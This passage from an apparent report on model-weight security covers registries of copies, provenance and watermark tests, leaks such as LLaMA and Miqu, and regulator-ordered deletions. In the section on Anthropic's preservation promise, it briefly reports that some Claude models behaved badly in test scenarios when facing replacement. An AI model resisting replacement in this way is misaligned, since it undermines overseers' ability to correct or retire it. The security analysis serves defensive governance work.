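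Backups are also hard to track because backup software often copies a whole disk on a schedule, whatever it contains, and then compresses or encrypts the result. A copy of Larch may therefore be inside an archive with an unrelated name and hash. The registry needs to list which disks each backup covers and when the backup expires, since the developer may not be able to remove one model from an old archive without destroying the rest.

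Engineers also have good reasons to keep old versions. *Model registry*, a guide to engineering practice under the EU's AI Act, recommends storing models so that a team can retrieve any version at any time. This helps when someone needs to explain how a system behaved last year, but it conflicts with a promise to delete them.

Partners hold copies on machines the developer can't search. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models beyond itself and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Even with only one partner, OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's records to list every copy. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that most production systems mix a company's own machines with outside providers'. Cloud storage services also commonly keep several physical copies of each file in case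 a disk fails, but the customer sees only one.

The obvious response is to keep fewer copies. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, advised developers to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with restricted access. It called this a prerequisite for many other controls and warned that even a developer with otherwise thorough security could lose its weights if less secure copies existed elsewhere. The experts agreed much less on how many people should have access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

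RAND's more recent advice, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), applies to AI systems of every kind. Its controls for weights include secure servers instead of local devices, hash and signature checks, and a "centralized inventory for production ML models". That wording covers models in use and doesn't clearly extend to checkpoints, research copies or the number of copies of each model. The guide also recommends regular backups as a defence against theft, which seems odd, because a backup helps a company recover its model but gives a thief another copy to steal. A developer that follows both recommendations should record each backup in the inventory when making it.

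Centralising is still more practical for weights than for some other secrets. In a separate report, RAND describes algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, as harder to protect than weights because they are spread among many people and places.

### How many events a good log misses

Even a reliable log is likely to miss something. As an illustration, suppose Larch's developer makes 2,000 copies and its software logs each one with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that the log includes every copy is 0.999 multiplied by itself 2,000 times:

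0.999^2000 ≈ 0.135

So the software misses two of the 2,000 copies on average, which makes the registry 99.9 per cent complete, but the chance that it logs every copy is only about 13.5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of logging all 2,000, the software could miss no more than about one copy in 39,000.

A model in daily use can generate many more than two thousand events. If each of Larch's 400 serving machines restarted once a week, they would load the weights 20,800 times in a year. At the same error rate, the log would miss about 21 of those loads, and the chance of missing none would be roughly one in a billion. Most of the missed copies would be erased from memory at the next restart, so the developer should focus on logging copies on disks and in archives, which last longer.

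Logging failures are unlikely to be independent, because software tends to fail for a whole site or a whole afternoon. Suppose instead that the 2,000 copies fall into 20 batches of 100, and that the log either records a batch or loses all of it, again with a one-in-a-thousand chance of loss. The log still misses two copies on average, but it now has a 98 per cent chance of missing none and a 2 per cent chance of missing a hundred or more. A developer could go for years without an error and then lose track of an entire data centre's copies, so an alarm for periods when a site sends no entries would be useful.

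### Estimating the copies that nobody has listed

Developers find missed copies through reconciliation. A program searches every disk the company controls, without using the registry's list of copies, and lists files that have registered hashes or look like model weights. Staff then compare the two lists and resolve each difference by adding an entry, correcting one or deleting a file.

In a second illustration, the registry lists 1,900 copies, the scan finds 1,800, and 1,750 appear in both. The scan therefore found 50 copies that the registry lacks, and the registry lists 150 that the scan did not find. Together, the two lists contain 1,950 distinct copies.

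There may be others that neither list contains, and ecologists have a method for this sort of problem. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, they catch some, mark them, put them back and see what share of the next catch has marks. Here the registered copies are the marked fish. The scan found 1,750 of the 1,900 registered copies, or about 92 per cent. If it was equally good at finding unregistered ones, then the 1,800 copies it found are about 92 per cent of the total:

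1,900 × 1,800 / 1,750 ≈ 1,954

That is about four more than the 1,950 on the two lists, so an estimated four copies are on neither list. The registry would be about 97 per cent complete. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, the estimate of four has a standard error of about two from chance alone.

Some of the 150 registered copies that the scan missed may no longer exist because staff deleted them without logging the deletion. If 100 of them are gone, the registry has only 1,800 valid entries and the estimated total falls to about 1,851. Staff should investigate the 150 entries before anyone estimates the total.

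The method also assumes that being in the registry makes a copy neither more nor less likely to turn up in the scan. A forgotten server can break this assumption. If nobody connected it to the logging software, and the scanning program gets its list of machines from the department that runs that software, both will miss the server and the estimate will be too low. A scan that starts from different information, such as electricity use or purchase records for disks, is more likely to find it.

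Deliberate hiding makes the estimate even less reliable. If an employee hides 30 extra copies, or 300, from both the registry and the scan, the figures are still 1,900, 1,800 and 1,750, and the estimate is still 1,954. The formula calculates the number of unseen copies from how often the lists miss copies that an honest search could have found, and that rate is unaffected by copies someone has kept out of both. A developer can use the estimate to measure its own carelessness, but shouldn't offer it as evidence that nobody has stolen the model.

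### Proving that a copy exists and proving that none does

An inspector can confirm any entry in the registry by going to the machine, hashing the file and comparing the hash with the one on record. To confirm that the registry is complete, the inspector would have to search every disk that could hold the weights, including other people's, and a 35-gigabyte file fits on almost any disk. Keepers of nuclear material can check whether any is missing from the store, but a check like that would not reveal a copied file, because the original stays in place.

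This asymmetry matters most for deletion. Suppose a court orders Larch's developer to destroy the model. The developer erases all 806 copies on its list, has a second person check each erasure, scans its storage again and finds nothing. It can then truthfully certify that it erased every copy it knew of and that a search of named systems on a given date found no others. The court may accept that in place of proof that Larch no longer exists, but anyone who relies on the certificate should understand the difference.

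If the order covers derivatives, the developer also has to find quantised, fine-tuned and merged versions of the model, and a search by hash will find only those whose conversions someone logged. For copies held by its cloud partner, the developer will probably have a signed statement of deletion. The signature proves who made the statement but not whether it is true, so the developer would need a right to inspect the partner's machines to check.

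Encryption makes the problem smaller. If every stored copy of Larch is encrypted and the developer destroys the key, all those copies become useless, including ones in old backups that nobody remembers. This method would need a policy that rules out any other way of retrieving keys, which RAND's 2024 report includes at its highest security level. But the developer still has to show that no other copy of the key exists, and a key is easier to hide than a model because it is far smaller. Destroying the key also doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted and saved.

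Better evidence that no unregistered copies exist has to come from limits on where copies could have gone. If the weights had always been kept in one sealed building whose connections could not carry out a file of that size, a search of the building that found no unregistered copies would be strong evidence that none existed anywhere. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a similar design, with strictly separated systems and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves millions of customers from several clouds could not easily run its main product this way.

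### Why an incomplete registry is still worth keeping

A registry is useful even though it can't prove that no unrecorded copies exist. Much of the benefit comes from the routine of keeping the record. When every copy needs a custodian and a reason, people ask for fewer copies, and the developer can remove access from machines that no longer need it.

A registry also shortens an investigation. Suppose a file turns up on a stranger's server and its hash matches a quantised version of Larch that the developer sent to only two sites. The hash can't show which copy leaked, but investigators can start with the two sites, their custodians and the date each copy arrived. They should also consider that the culprit may have used an unlisted copy.

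An incomplete registry is most useful against careless copying, which is probably much more common than theft. Someone probably made each of the 50 unlisted copies in the illustration for an ordinary reason, such as a test that finished months ago. Staff can delete the copy, ask how it got there and fix the tool that failed to log it. If the next scan covers the same disks and finds 20 unlisted copies, the developer has some evidence that its controls are improving. If the scan covers fewer disks, the drop may only reflect the smaller search, so the developer should record which disks it searched and what it found.

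## Experiments and repository data on tracing released weights

A developer can search for copies missing from the registry on its own disks, but not on those of everyone who has downloaded a model it published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version, which it could do because it ran the model on its own service. It couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

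Someone who finds a model can still try to trace its origin by examining it. A hash can identify an exact copy, but identifying an altered one requires other methods. Developers can put a mark in the weights before release. Investigators can test whether two models were trained independently, or compare many models to infer which were derived from which. Casper and colleagues also discuss cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained, which currently take too much computation for models with billions of weights.

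### Marks placed in the weights

A watermark is a property that a developer adds to a model so it can recognise the model later. Some watermarks are behaviours. The developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, then sends that prompt to any service it suspects of running the model.

Other marks are faint patterns in the weights themselves, and checking for one requires the file. In a simple version, a secret key assigns a plus or a minus to each of a million weights, and the developer moves each weight in that direction by 1 per cent of the weights' typical size. To look for the mark, the developer multiplies each weight by its assigned sign and adds up the results. In an unmarked model the pluses and minuses nearly cancel, leaving a total of around 1,000 times the typical weight. The mark adds 10,000 times the typical weight, so it stands out even though each change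 was tiny. With Larch's 70 billion weights, a much fainter pattern could be detected.

A mark can also identify a single copy, which a hash can't do when the copies are identical. If Larch's developer gave its cloud partner a version with a unique pattern, a leaked file with that pattern would point to the partner. The registry would need an entry for each marked version, since each has a different hash. Marking individual copies doesn't work for a public release, where everyone downloads the same file.

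Later changes to a model can weaken a mark. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have no standard benchmark for comparing how long different marks last. They read the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025 and found no mention of any provenance technique. Some of those developers may have marked their models anyway and had some reason to keep the marks secret, but an investigator can't count on finding one.

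### Testing whether two models were trained independently

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their training started from separately drawn random weights. A fine-tuned version of Larch is therefore dependent on Larch. A student model trained from its own random weights on Larch's answers is independent, so these tests can't detect distillation.

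Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units. Their initial order is arbitrary, but training and fine-tuning normally don't change it. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the two are in the same position. If the models are independent, the positions of paired units should be unrelated. Even ten units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so a perfect match by chance is very unlikely.

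The test turns the degree of agreement into a p-value, the probability that two independent models would agree at least that closely. It then combines the p-values from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models that shared the architecture of Meta's seven-billion-weight Llama models. Six had been trained from scratch, and the other 15 were fine-tuned from those six. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were dependent, and the test found all of them, with p-values too small for the software to store. One of the models was Llemma, a mathematics model made from Llama 2 through two rounds of fine-tuning. Those rounds added 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of what Llama 2 received. The same test linked a leaked 70-billion-weight model to Llama 2.

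An investigator can choose the test's false-alarm rate. A p-value threshold of 0.05 would flag 5 per cent of independent pairs as matches, but the true matches had p-values so close to zero that a threshold of one in a billion would still have caught all of them. The false-alarm rate is guaranteed only under assumptions about how at least one of the models was trained. The test also requires both sets of weights and a shared architecture.

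A second version of the test works across different architectures and is harder to fool, but has no mathematical guarantee. It also found all 69 dependent pairs. On the 141 independent pairs, its results were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. For a harder case, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four stages of training. The test gave values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. The last would be a false alarm at the usual 5 per cent threshold, though not at a strict one.

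These results are impressive, but an experiment on 141 pairs can't by itself establish a very low false-alarm rate. Even if a test raised no false alarms on that many pairs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2 per cent.

The second version of the test can also trace parts of models. Meta made its Llama 3.2 model with three billion weights by cutting down a model with eight billion, and the test identified which layers of the larger model Meta had probably kept. Neither version can determine whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a common ancestor.

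### Testing a model through its answers

An investigator often can't get a suspect model's weights because the company only lets customers send the model questions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parents and a set of unrelated "control" models, and records the first token of each answer. The test reports a match if the suspect's first tokens match those of one possible parent significantly more often than those of every other model.

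Suppose a suspect model gives the same first token as Larch on 40 per cent of 3,000 prompts, and the closest control model does so on 30 per cent. That gap is about eight times the standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation. Chance could easily explain a gap between 31 and 30 per cent.

The researchers tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face in two collections, one of models with one to four billion weights and the other of smaller, more varied models. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were correct. When the researchers chose the prompts more carefully, they got similar results with only 500.

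With more prompts, the test found more derivatives but also more coincidental similarities. Among the smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives found from 56 to 77 per cent and lowered the share of matches that were correct from 95 to 92 per cent.

The share of correct matches depends heavily on the control models. When the researchers picked only four controls at random, it fell to 55 per cent among the larger models and below 10 per cent among the smaller ones. Two medical models may give similar answers because they were trained on similar texts, and a control group without any medical models would make that similarity look like evidence that one descends from the other.

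Comparing outputs worked less well for Zhu and colleagues. They measured the distance between two models' predictions without using controls, and found that CodeLlama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than some unrelated models were. Controls seem to solve much of this problem, but Nikolić and colleagues still found that the true parent was the most similar model in only 93 per cent of cases in one collection and 89 per cent in the other.

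Their test assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to avoid detection. *Stemma* (2026) makes the same assumption but makes fuller use of the developer's access to the source model. It builds its fingerprint from that model's exact probabilities for each next token, and needs only ordinary text replies from the suspect. This suits Larch's developer, which has its own model in full but can only send questions to a stranger's chatbot.

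### Inferring a family tree from weights

Pairwise tests can show that two models are related without showing how. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes a method for reconstructing a whole family tree from the models' weights, without documentation. The method relies on the finding that models close together in the tree tend to have similar weights.

Suppose Larch is at distance 1 from model A and distance 2 from model B, and A and B are at distance 1 from each other. Linking Larch to A and A to B gives a total distance of 2, while linking Larch directly to both gives 3. The method selects the shorter tree, in which B descends from Larch through A. The reverse order would fit the distances equally well, so the method also uses patterns in how weights change during training to work out which model came first.

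Merged models don't fit into such a tree because they have several parents. Casper and colleagues list mixed ancestry and deliberate attempts to hide a model's origins among the problems that current methods leave unsolved. Comparing every pair of models is also impractical, since two million models form about 2 trillion pairs. A developer looking only for relatives of its own model would need a much more manageable 2 million comparisons, but it would have to keep testing new uploads.

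The method also can't place a model that is missing from its data. If a company fine-tuned Larch to make A, developed A further into B, and published only B, the tree would show B as a direct child of Larch.

### Why most matches can be wrong

Even an accurate test can return mostly false matches when true derivatives are rare. Suppose a repository holds 2 million models, 500 of them derived from Larch, and that a test detects 90 per cent of true derivatives but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other models.

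The test finds 450 of the 500 derivatives. It also wrongly flags 19,995 of the remaining 1,999,500 models, or 1 per cent. The developer gets 20,445 matches, and only about 2 per cent of them are actual derivatives.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. The table shows the results when all tests have the same error rates and the developer keeps only the models that match on every test.

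| Number of independent tests | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 450 | 19,995 | 2% |
| Two | 405 | 200 | 67% |
| Three | about 365 | 2 | 99% |

The second test needs to run only on the 20,445 models that the first one flagged, so it can be slower and more expensive. It improves accuracy, but the developer misses more derivatives, 95 of the 500 after both tests.

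Real tests may not be independent. Two tests that both compare answers could wrongly match the same pair of medical models. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms, nearly 10,000 false alarms would remain and only 4 per cent of the matches would be correct. It would be better to compare answers in the first test and weights in the second, since a coincidental similarity in two models' answers shouldn't make their internal units match.

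Another solution is a stricter test. Reducing the false matches to 50 while still finding 450 derivatives would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 40,000. The exact test by Zhu and colleagues can be set to that rate if its assumptions hold and the weights are available.

False alarms are a much smaller problem when the investigator already has a reason for suspicion. If 50 of 100 suspected models derive from Larch, the original test finds 45 of them and gives an average of 0.5 false alarms. Nikolić and colleagues likewise found that nearly all matches were correct when they tested for one suspected parent rather than searching among many.

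For the same reason, their 90 to 95 per cent figure wouldn't carry over to a search of all of Hugging Face. That figure is the share of reported matches that were correct, which depends on how many derivatives there were to find. In their collection of smaller models, 383 of the 531 were derived from others. To estimate how many false matches a large search would return, a developer would need the share of unrelated models that the test wrongly flags, which their paper doesn't give.

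### What Hugging Face records about ancestry

Many uploaders say which model theirs came from, which makes testing unnecessary if they are telling the truth. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million Hugging Face models and used these declarations to draw family trees.

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, report that under 30 per cent of models name a parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* had reported a year earlier that over 60 per cent lacked information about their ancestry. Some of these models were trained from scratch, so have no parent to declare, and the share of derivatives with a missing parent must therefore be lower than these figures suggest. Nobody can work out how much lower without knowing which models are derivatives.

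Even simple counts of documentation differ between studies. Laufer and colleagues found that 67 per cent of models had a model card, the page that describes a model and its uses, while Horwitz and colleagues wrote that more than half had none. The two groups collected their data at different times and may have treated empty cards differently.

When uploaders declare which model theirs was derived from, the recorded family trees can be large. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were derived directly from IBM's model. Thirteen of those were quantised versions, and only two of the eighteen had descendants. In other families on the site, some models were nearly 40 generations from the original model.

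If even one uploader doesn't name a model's parent, that model and all its descendants look like a separate family. The independence tests could reconnect them, as they did for Llemma and Llama 2, but someone would first have to suspect the connection or search the whole site for it.

Documentation also gets thinner from one generation to the next. On average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and roughly 30 per cent of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated. For tracing, a card's length matters less than whether it names the right parent.

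### Licences that change along the way

A licence could in principle preserve the record of a model's ancestry. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, so each recipient should learn where the model came from.

Many uploaders change the licence when they release a derivative model. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the licences differed in about 15 per cent of them, or roughly 48,000. Most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions on use.

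Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. That is plausible, but some uploaders may have accepted a default setting or misunderstood the original terms. Either way, a model's listed licence is weak evidence of its origins. Requirements that each user must pass on to the next also seem to fail quite often when nobody checks.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences allowing open use were losing download share to licences with acceptable-use policies. This is compatible with the finding that people who modify models drop licence restrictions, because popular new models may be released with more restrictions.

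### What download counts leave out

*Economies of Open Intelligence* also reports that fine-tuned models accounted for 21 per cent of the site's downloads, models with continued general training for 16 per cent and quantised models for 4 per cent. In a further breakdown, models that had gone through two or more rounds of changes accounted for 7 per cent. Four people had to annotate models by hand, partly to establish whether each one derived from another, because the site's own records weren't enough.

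Download counts help identify which models deserve attention. If a popular model turns out to have a backdoor, its most downloaded derivatives are a sensible place to start. But the counts record only that a model was downloaded, not where the copy is now or whether it still exists.

Suppose a company downloads Larch once and copies it to 400 machines. Hugging Face counts one download. If each machine fetches the file itself, the site counts 400, and another 400 whenever they all restart and fetch it again. The company has the same number of working copies in each case. Deleting a file or passing a copy to a colleague on a drive doesn't change the count either.

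The 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b could have produced far fewer than 3 million lasting copies, or more than 3 million. Hugging Face might be able to identify some of the accounts or networks that downloaded a file, but it couldn't track the file after the download.

### Visible lineage and private copies

Declarations in repositories give the ancestry of a minority of public models. The experiments show that tests can identify the ancestry of many of the others when an investigator has the weights or can at least query the model. If Larch's developer released it openly, a determined search might identify most of its public descendants, although disguised, distilled and merged models would be harder to trace.

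Horwitz and colleagues believe that companies and research laboratories hold many more models than the public sites do, but no public count exists to check this. Comparing a registry with a scan doesn't help estimate the number of private copies, because they appear in neither.

A rule requiring developers to list every copy of a model they have published would therefore make little sense. The EU code doesn't require this, since its commitment ends at publication. A more realistic rule would require repositories to ask every uploader for the model's parent and to test a sample of the answers.

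Some private copies become partly visible when a company uses them to run a public service. An investigator could query the service and find strong evidence that it runs a version of Larch, but couldn't tell from the answers how many copies the company had.

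## Cases of leaked, transferred, deleted and retired weights

Outsiders usually learn about private copies of a model only when someone publishes one. In March 2023 a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a download link for LLaMA, a language model that Meta had announced the month before. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

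### Two leaks and the people who had permission

CyberScoop reported that Meta had already given LLaMA's weights to selected researchers, whom it approved case by case. The approval process must have left Meta with a list of recipients. But it wasn't a list of copies, because each recipient could copy the file any number of times without telling Meta.

Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked copy contained the leaker's unique identifier, a code intended for tracing leaks, and that Meta took no action in the following days. Meta doesn't appear to have confirmed that the code existed. If the code existed, Meta could have matched it to one name on its list. That person might not have been the leaker, since a colleague with access to the same folder could have posted the file.

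A complete registry would have listed the copies of LLaMA on the researchers' own machines and who was responsible for each, which would have shortened an investigation but wouldn't have stopped the model from spreading. People shared it as a torrent, where everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there was no central server from which to count the copies or withdraw the file. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they are published, and a leak has the same effect.

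In June 2023, senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse and how it was changing its policies (U.S. Senate, 2023). By then, a registry could have helped show only what Meta had done before the leak.

A month later Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for general download. Mistral, a French AI company, used it to train a model for a few early customers, and in January 2024 a quantised copy of that model appeared online under the name Miqu. Some users suspected Mistral of leaking its own model, according to VentureBeat. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers".

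Mistral therefore believed it knew which customer the copy came from. Mensch said the model carried a watermark but did not say how the company had traced the copy. If every customer had received the same watermark, the company must have found the source some other way.

Marking each customer's copy differently could narrow the search for a leaker. Suppose Larch's developer gives the weights to 40 customers and 50 people at each can read the file. If every customer has the same file, there are 2,000 suspects. Separate marks reduce them to 50, and a record of who opened or copied the file might reduce them further. But a registry that lists only the 40 deliveries would not help narrow the search within the customer's offices, where Mistral's leak began.

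Mensch called Miqu an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly", which suggests that the company didn't guard it closely. But The Decoder reported that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most early comparisons by users. A developer that stops tracking a version as soon as it has a newer one may therefore be stopping too early.

### Reports since 2025

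No developer appears to have confirmed a leak or theft of an unreleased frontier model's weights between January 2025 and late November 2026. There have been reports of other unauthorised access. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a claim that someone had used Claude Mythos Preview without permission through a vendor's systems, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had limited access to about 40 companies because of the model's hacking abilities. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told the magazine that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable.

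News coverage often uses "leak" both when outsiders obtain a model's weights and when they only get into a service that runs the model. An outsider who gets into a service can question the model without receiving the weights, and the company can end that access by cancelling a password. Nothing in Fortune's account indicates that anyone copied the Mythos weights. A complete weight registry would have been of little use in this investigation because the access did not require moving a copy. The relevant records were those showing who had logged in and from where.

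### The OpenAI model at Los Alamos

Transfers that go as planned are less well documented than leaks because there is no failure to explain. OpenAI's delivery of a model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, is one of the few that developers have discussed publicly. OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer shared by researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

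Keating (2026) reported in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases and with an armed escort. Van der Weij quoted this passage. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running o3 on a classified network.

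Physical delivery makes part of the record easy to keep, because there is a date, a courier and a known set of drives. But the drives still hold a copy of the weights after installation. A complete registry would record whether OpenAI took the drives back, whether anyone erased them and who checked. The public accounts don't cover what happened to them.

Keating also reports that the machine moved to the secure network in August, three months after the weights arrived. If that order is right, the file stayed on the same computer while the people who could reach it changed. A registry that listed only devices would not have needed a new entry, but OpenAI would have had good reason to add one, because its staff may have lost the ability to inspect the copy then.

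The laboratory didn't say in its announcement who keeps the record of copies. OpenAI must know what it delivered, but only people with access to Venado can see how many copies are on its disks, in its backups and in the memory of its 2,560 main processors. For OpenAI's registry to be complete, the laboratory would have to report those numbers, which it might consider secret. The two could agree to have someone with security clearance count the copies and tell OpenAI only the total and the date. OpenAI couldn't check the total, but a dated count from a named person is better than a registry entry that lists only "Los Alamos".

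### Models that cloud companies run

Cloud companies offer closed models to far more customers than a weapons laboratory does. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists when its models leave service, separates platforms that Anthropic operates from those that its partners operate. Google and Microsoft each sell access to Claude through a platform that Anthropic operates. Amazon operates Bedrock, Google operates a second service, and both companies set their own retirement dates on those platforms.

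A model can therefore be retired on Anthropic's list and still be running at Amazon. Product names also don't reliably show who runs the platform, since Anthropic runs it for only one of the two Google services. A registry entry for such a copy would need separate fields for the machine's owner, the service's operator and the person responsible for the weights.

Amazon and Google are best placed to count the serving copies on the partner-run platforms. Anthropic doesn't say on that page whether the two companies report their counts to it, and customers have little reason to ask, since they only need to know when their requests will start to fail.

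These arrangements have not led to any publicly confirmed loss of weights. If one did, the investigation would probably begin with the two companies comparing their records. Their contract should specify whose records prevail if the two sets conflict, and how soon after a model's retirement the partner must erase its copies.

### Models that regulators ordered destroyed

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to destroy models because of how they obtained the training data. It accused Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever, of misleading users about face recognition, keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and using faces from users' pictures to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the deactivated users' photos, the face data and any model or algorithm it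 had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information.

In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled with the government over Kurbo, a weight-management app for children. The government had accused the company of collecting children's personal information without properly notifying their parents or getting the parents' consent. WW paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to destroy the models it had built with that information.

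Each order gave the company 90 days to destroy the models and required it to confirm the destruction in writing. The companies also had to file compliance reports under penalty of perjury. FTC staff could demand documents and further reports, but neither order provided for an outside assessor to search the company's storage. The FTC doesn't appear to have published the results of any check, so the public evidence that the models are gone consists of the companies' own statements.

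A penalty for perjury strongly deters lying, but an executive who did not know about a backup could honestly swear that the company had destroyed everything.

The orders also defined the models by their data rather than by name. Everalbum couldn't have worked out which models to destroy from a list of where every model was stored. It needed a record linking each dataset to the training runs that used it, and each run to the models it produced. Suppose Larch's developer learns that one of its datasets contains photos it had no right to use. The dataset went into three training runs, and engineers later made 40 fine-tuned versions of the results. An order worded like Everalbum's would cover all 43 models. If nobody had recorded which models ten of the fine-tuned versions were made from, the developer might destroy only 33 models and believe it had finished.

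Companies therefore have an incentive to keep poor records, because the fewer links a company records between its data and its models, the fewer models it can be expected to identify when it receives an order. A regulator could weaken that incentive by requiring the company to destroy any model whose training data it can't account for. That rule would be harsh for old research models, but it would give companies a reason to keep good records.

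### Models that Anthropic promised to keep

When developers retire a model, they usually stop serving it without saying what happens to the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public and, from then on, every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

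Anthropic gave several reasons for the promise. Some people prefer an older model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement, and the company hoped treating retirement more gently would make this less likely. Most speculatively, it thought the models might have interests of their own. It called the promise a small, low-cost first step.

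Anthropic's later document describing the character it wants Claude to have adds an exception to the promise for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights, which would cover an order like the one against Everalbum. It also says that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. A successor would then need the registry as well as the files, to know which model is on each encrypted drive and who has the keys.

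A retired model may still be in use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users of the company's website could still use the model and that others could apply for access. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models. A registry that marked Opus 3 as "retired" and assumed that only archived copies remained would have been wrong from the date of retirement.

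Anthropic's list shows six more models leaving service between February and August 2026. Anthropic has promised to keep at least one copy of each, so the number of models in its archive can only grow unless one of the exceptions applies. Some critics want Anthropic to go further. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects to how AI companies take models out of service, which storing the weights doesn't address. Keeping every model in service would mean keeping copies on serving machines as well as in the archive.

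Outsiders could check this promise more easily than a promise to delete, by matching the archived file's hash to the one recorded when the model was in service. Anthropic could also load the model and compare a few of its answers with old ones to show that the file still works. The commitment doesn't provide for inspections, although one a year would probably be enough.

### Keeping a model safe from loss and from theft

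A company that wants to preserve a model needs more than one copy in case a disk fails or a building burns down, but RAND advises limiting the number of copies. This conflict worsens for Anthropic as its archive grows.

An example with invented numbers shows how each extra copy changes the risks of loss and theft. Suppose that each archived copy of Larch has a 1 per cent chance of being lost in any year and a 0.1 per cent chance of being stolen. Suppose also that these events are independent, and that the developer replaces any lost copy from a surviving one at the end of each year. The table gives the chances over 20 years.

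| Archived copies | Chance of losing the model | Chance that someone steals a copy |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18% | 2.0% |
| Two | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Three | 0.002% | 5.8% |

The second copy nearly doubles the risk of theft but makes losing the model about 90 times less likely. The third adds as much risk of theft as the second did and removes a risk of loss that was already small. On these numbers, the developer should keep two copies in different places. A developer more worried about fires or failures affecting both sites at once might reasonably want three.

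Encrypting the archive reduces the harm from theft, but the developer then has to preserve the key for as long as the archive, because losing it would make the model unrecoverable. The developer could split the key into five parts, any three of which can rebuild it, and give each part to a different person. The registry would then have to track the parts of the key as well as the copies of the model, and record a new holder whenever an existing one left the company.

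An archived model is also likely to fall eventually under the EU code's exemption for models less capable than one whose weights are publicly available to download. The company could then monitor its copies of that model less closely than any others, despite having promised to keep them the longest.

It is easier to decide what to do with intermediate checkpoints. Anthropic's promise covers models that it released or used significantly, so the company can delete most of the checkpoints from a training run without breaking it. For Larch, that would mean keeping two archived copies of the finished model and erasing nearly 300 earlier versions. This would reduce the number of files worth guarding more than forgoing a third backup would.

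### The losses that nobody publishes

The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because someone posted the weights on a public message board. A thief who wanted to use a model, sell it or study it for a government would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and a developer that noticed the theft might prefer not to tell its customers. The absence of confirmed thefts in 2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

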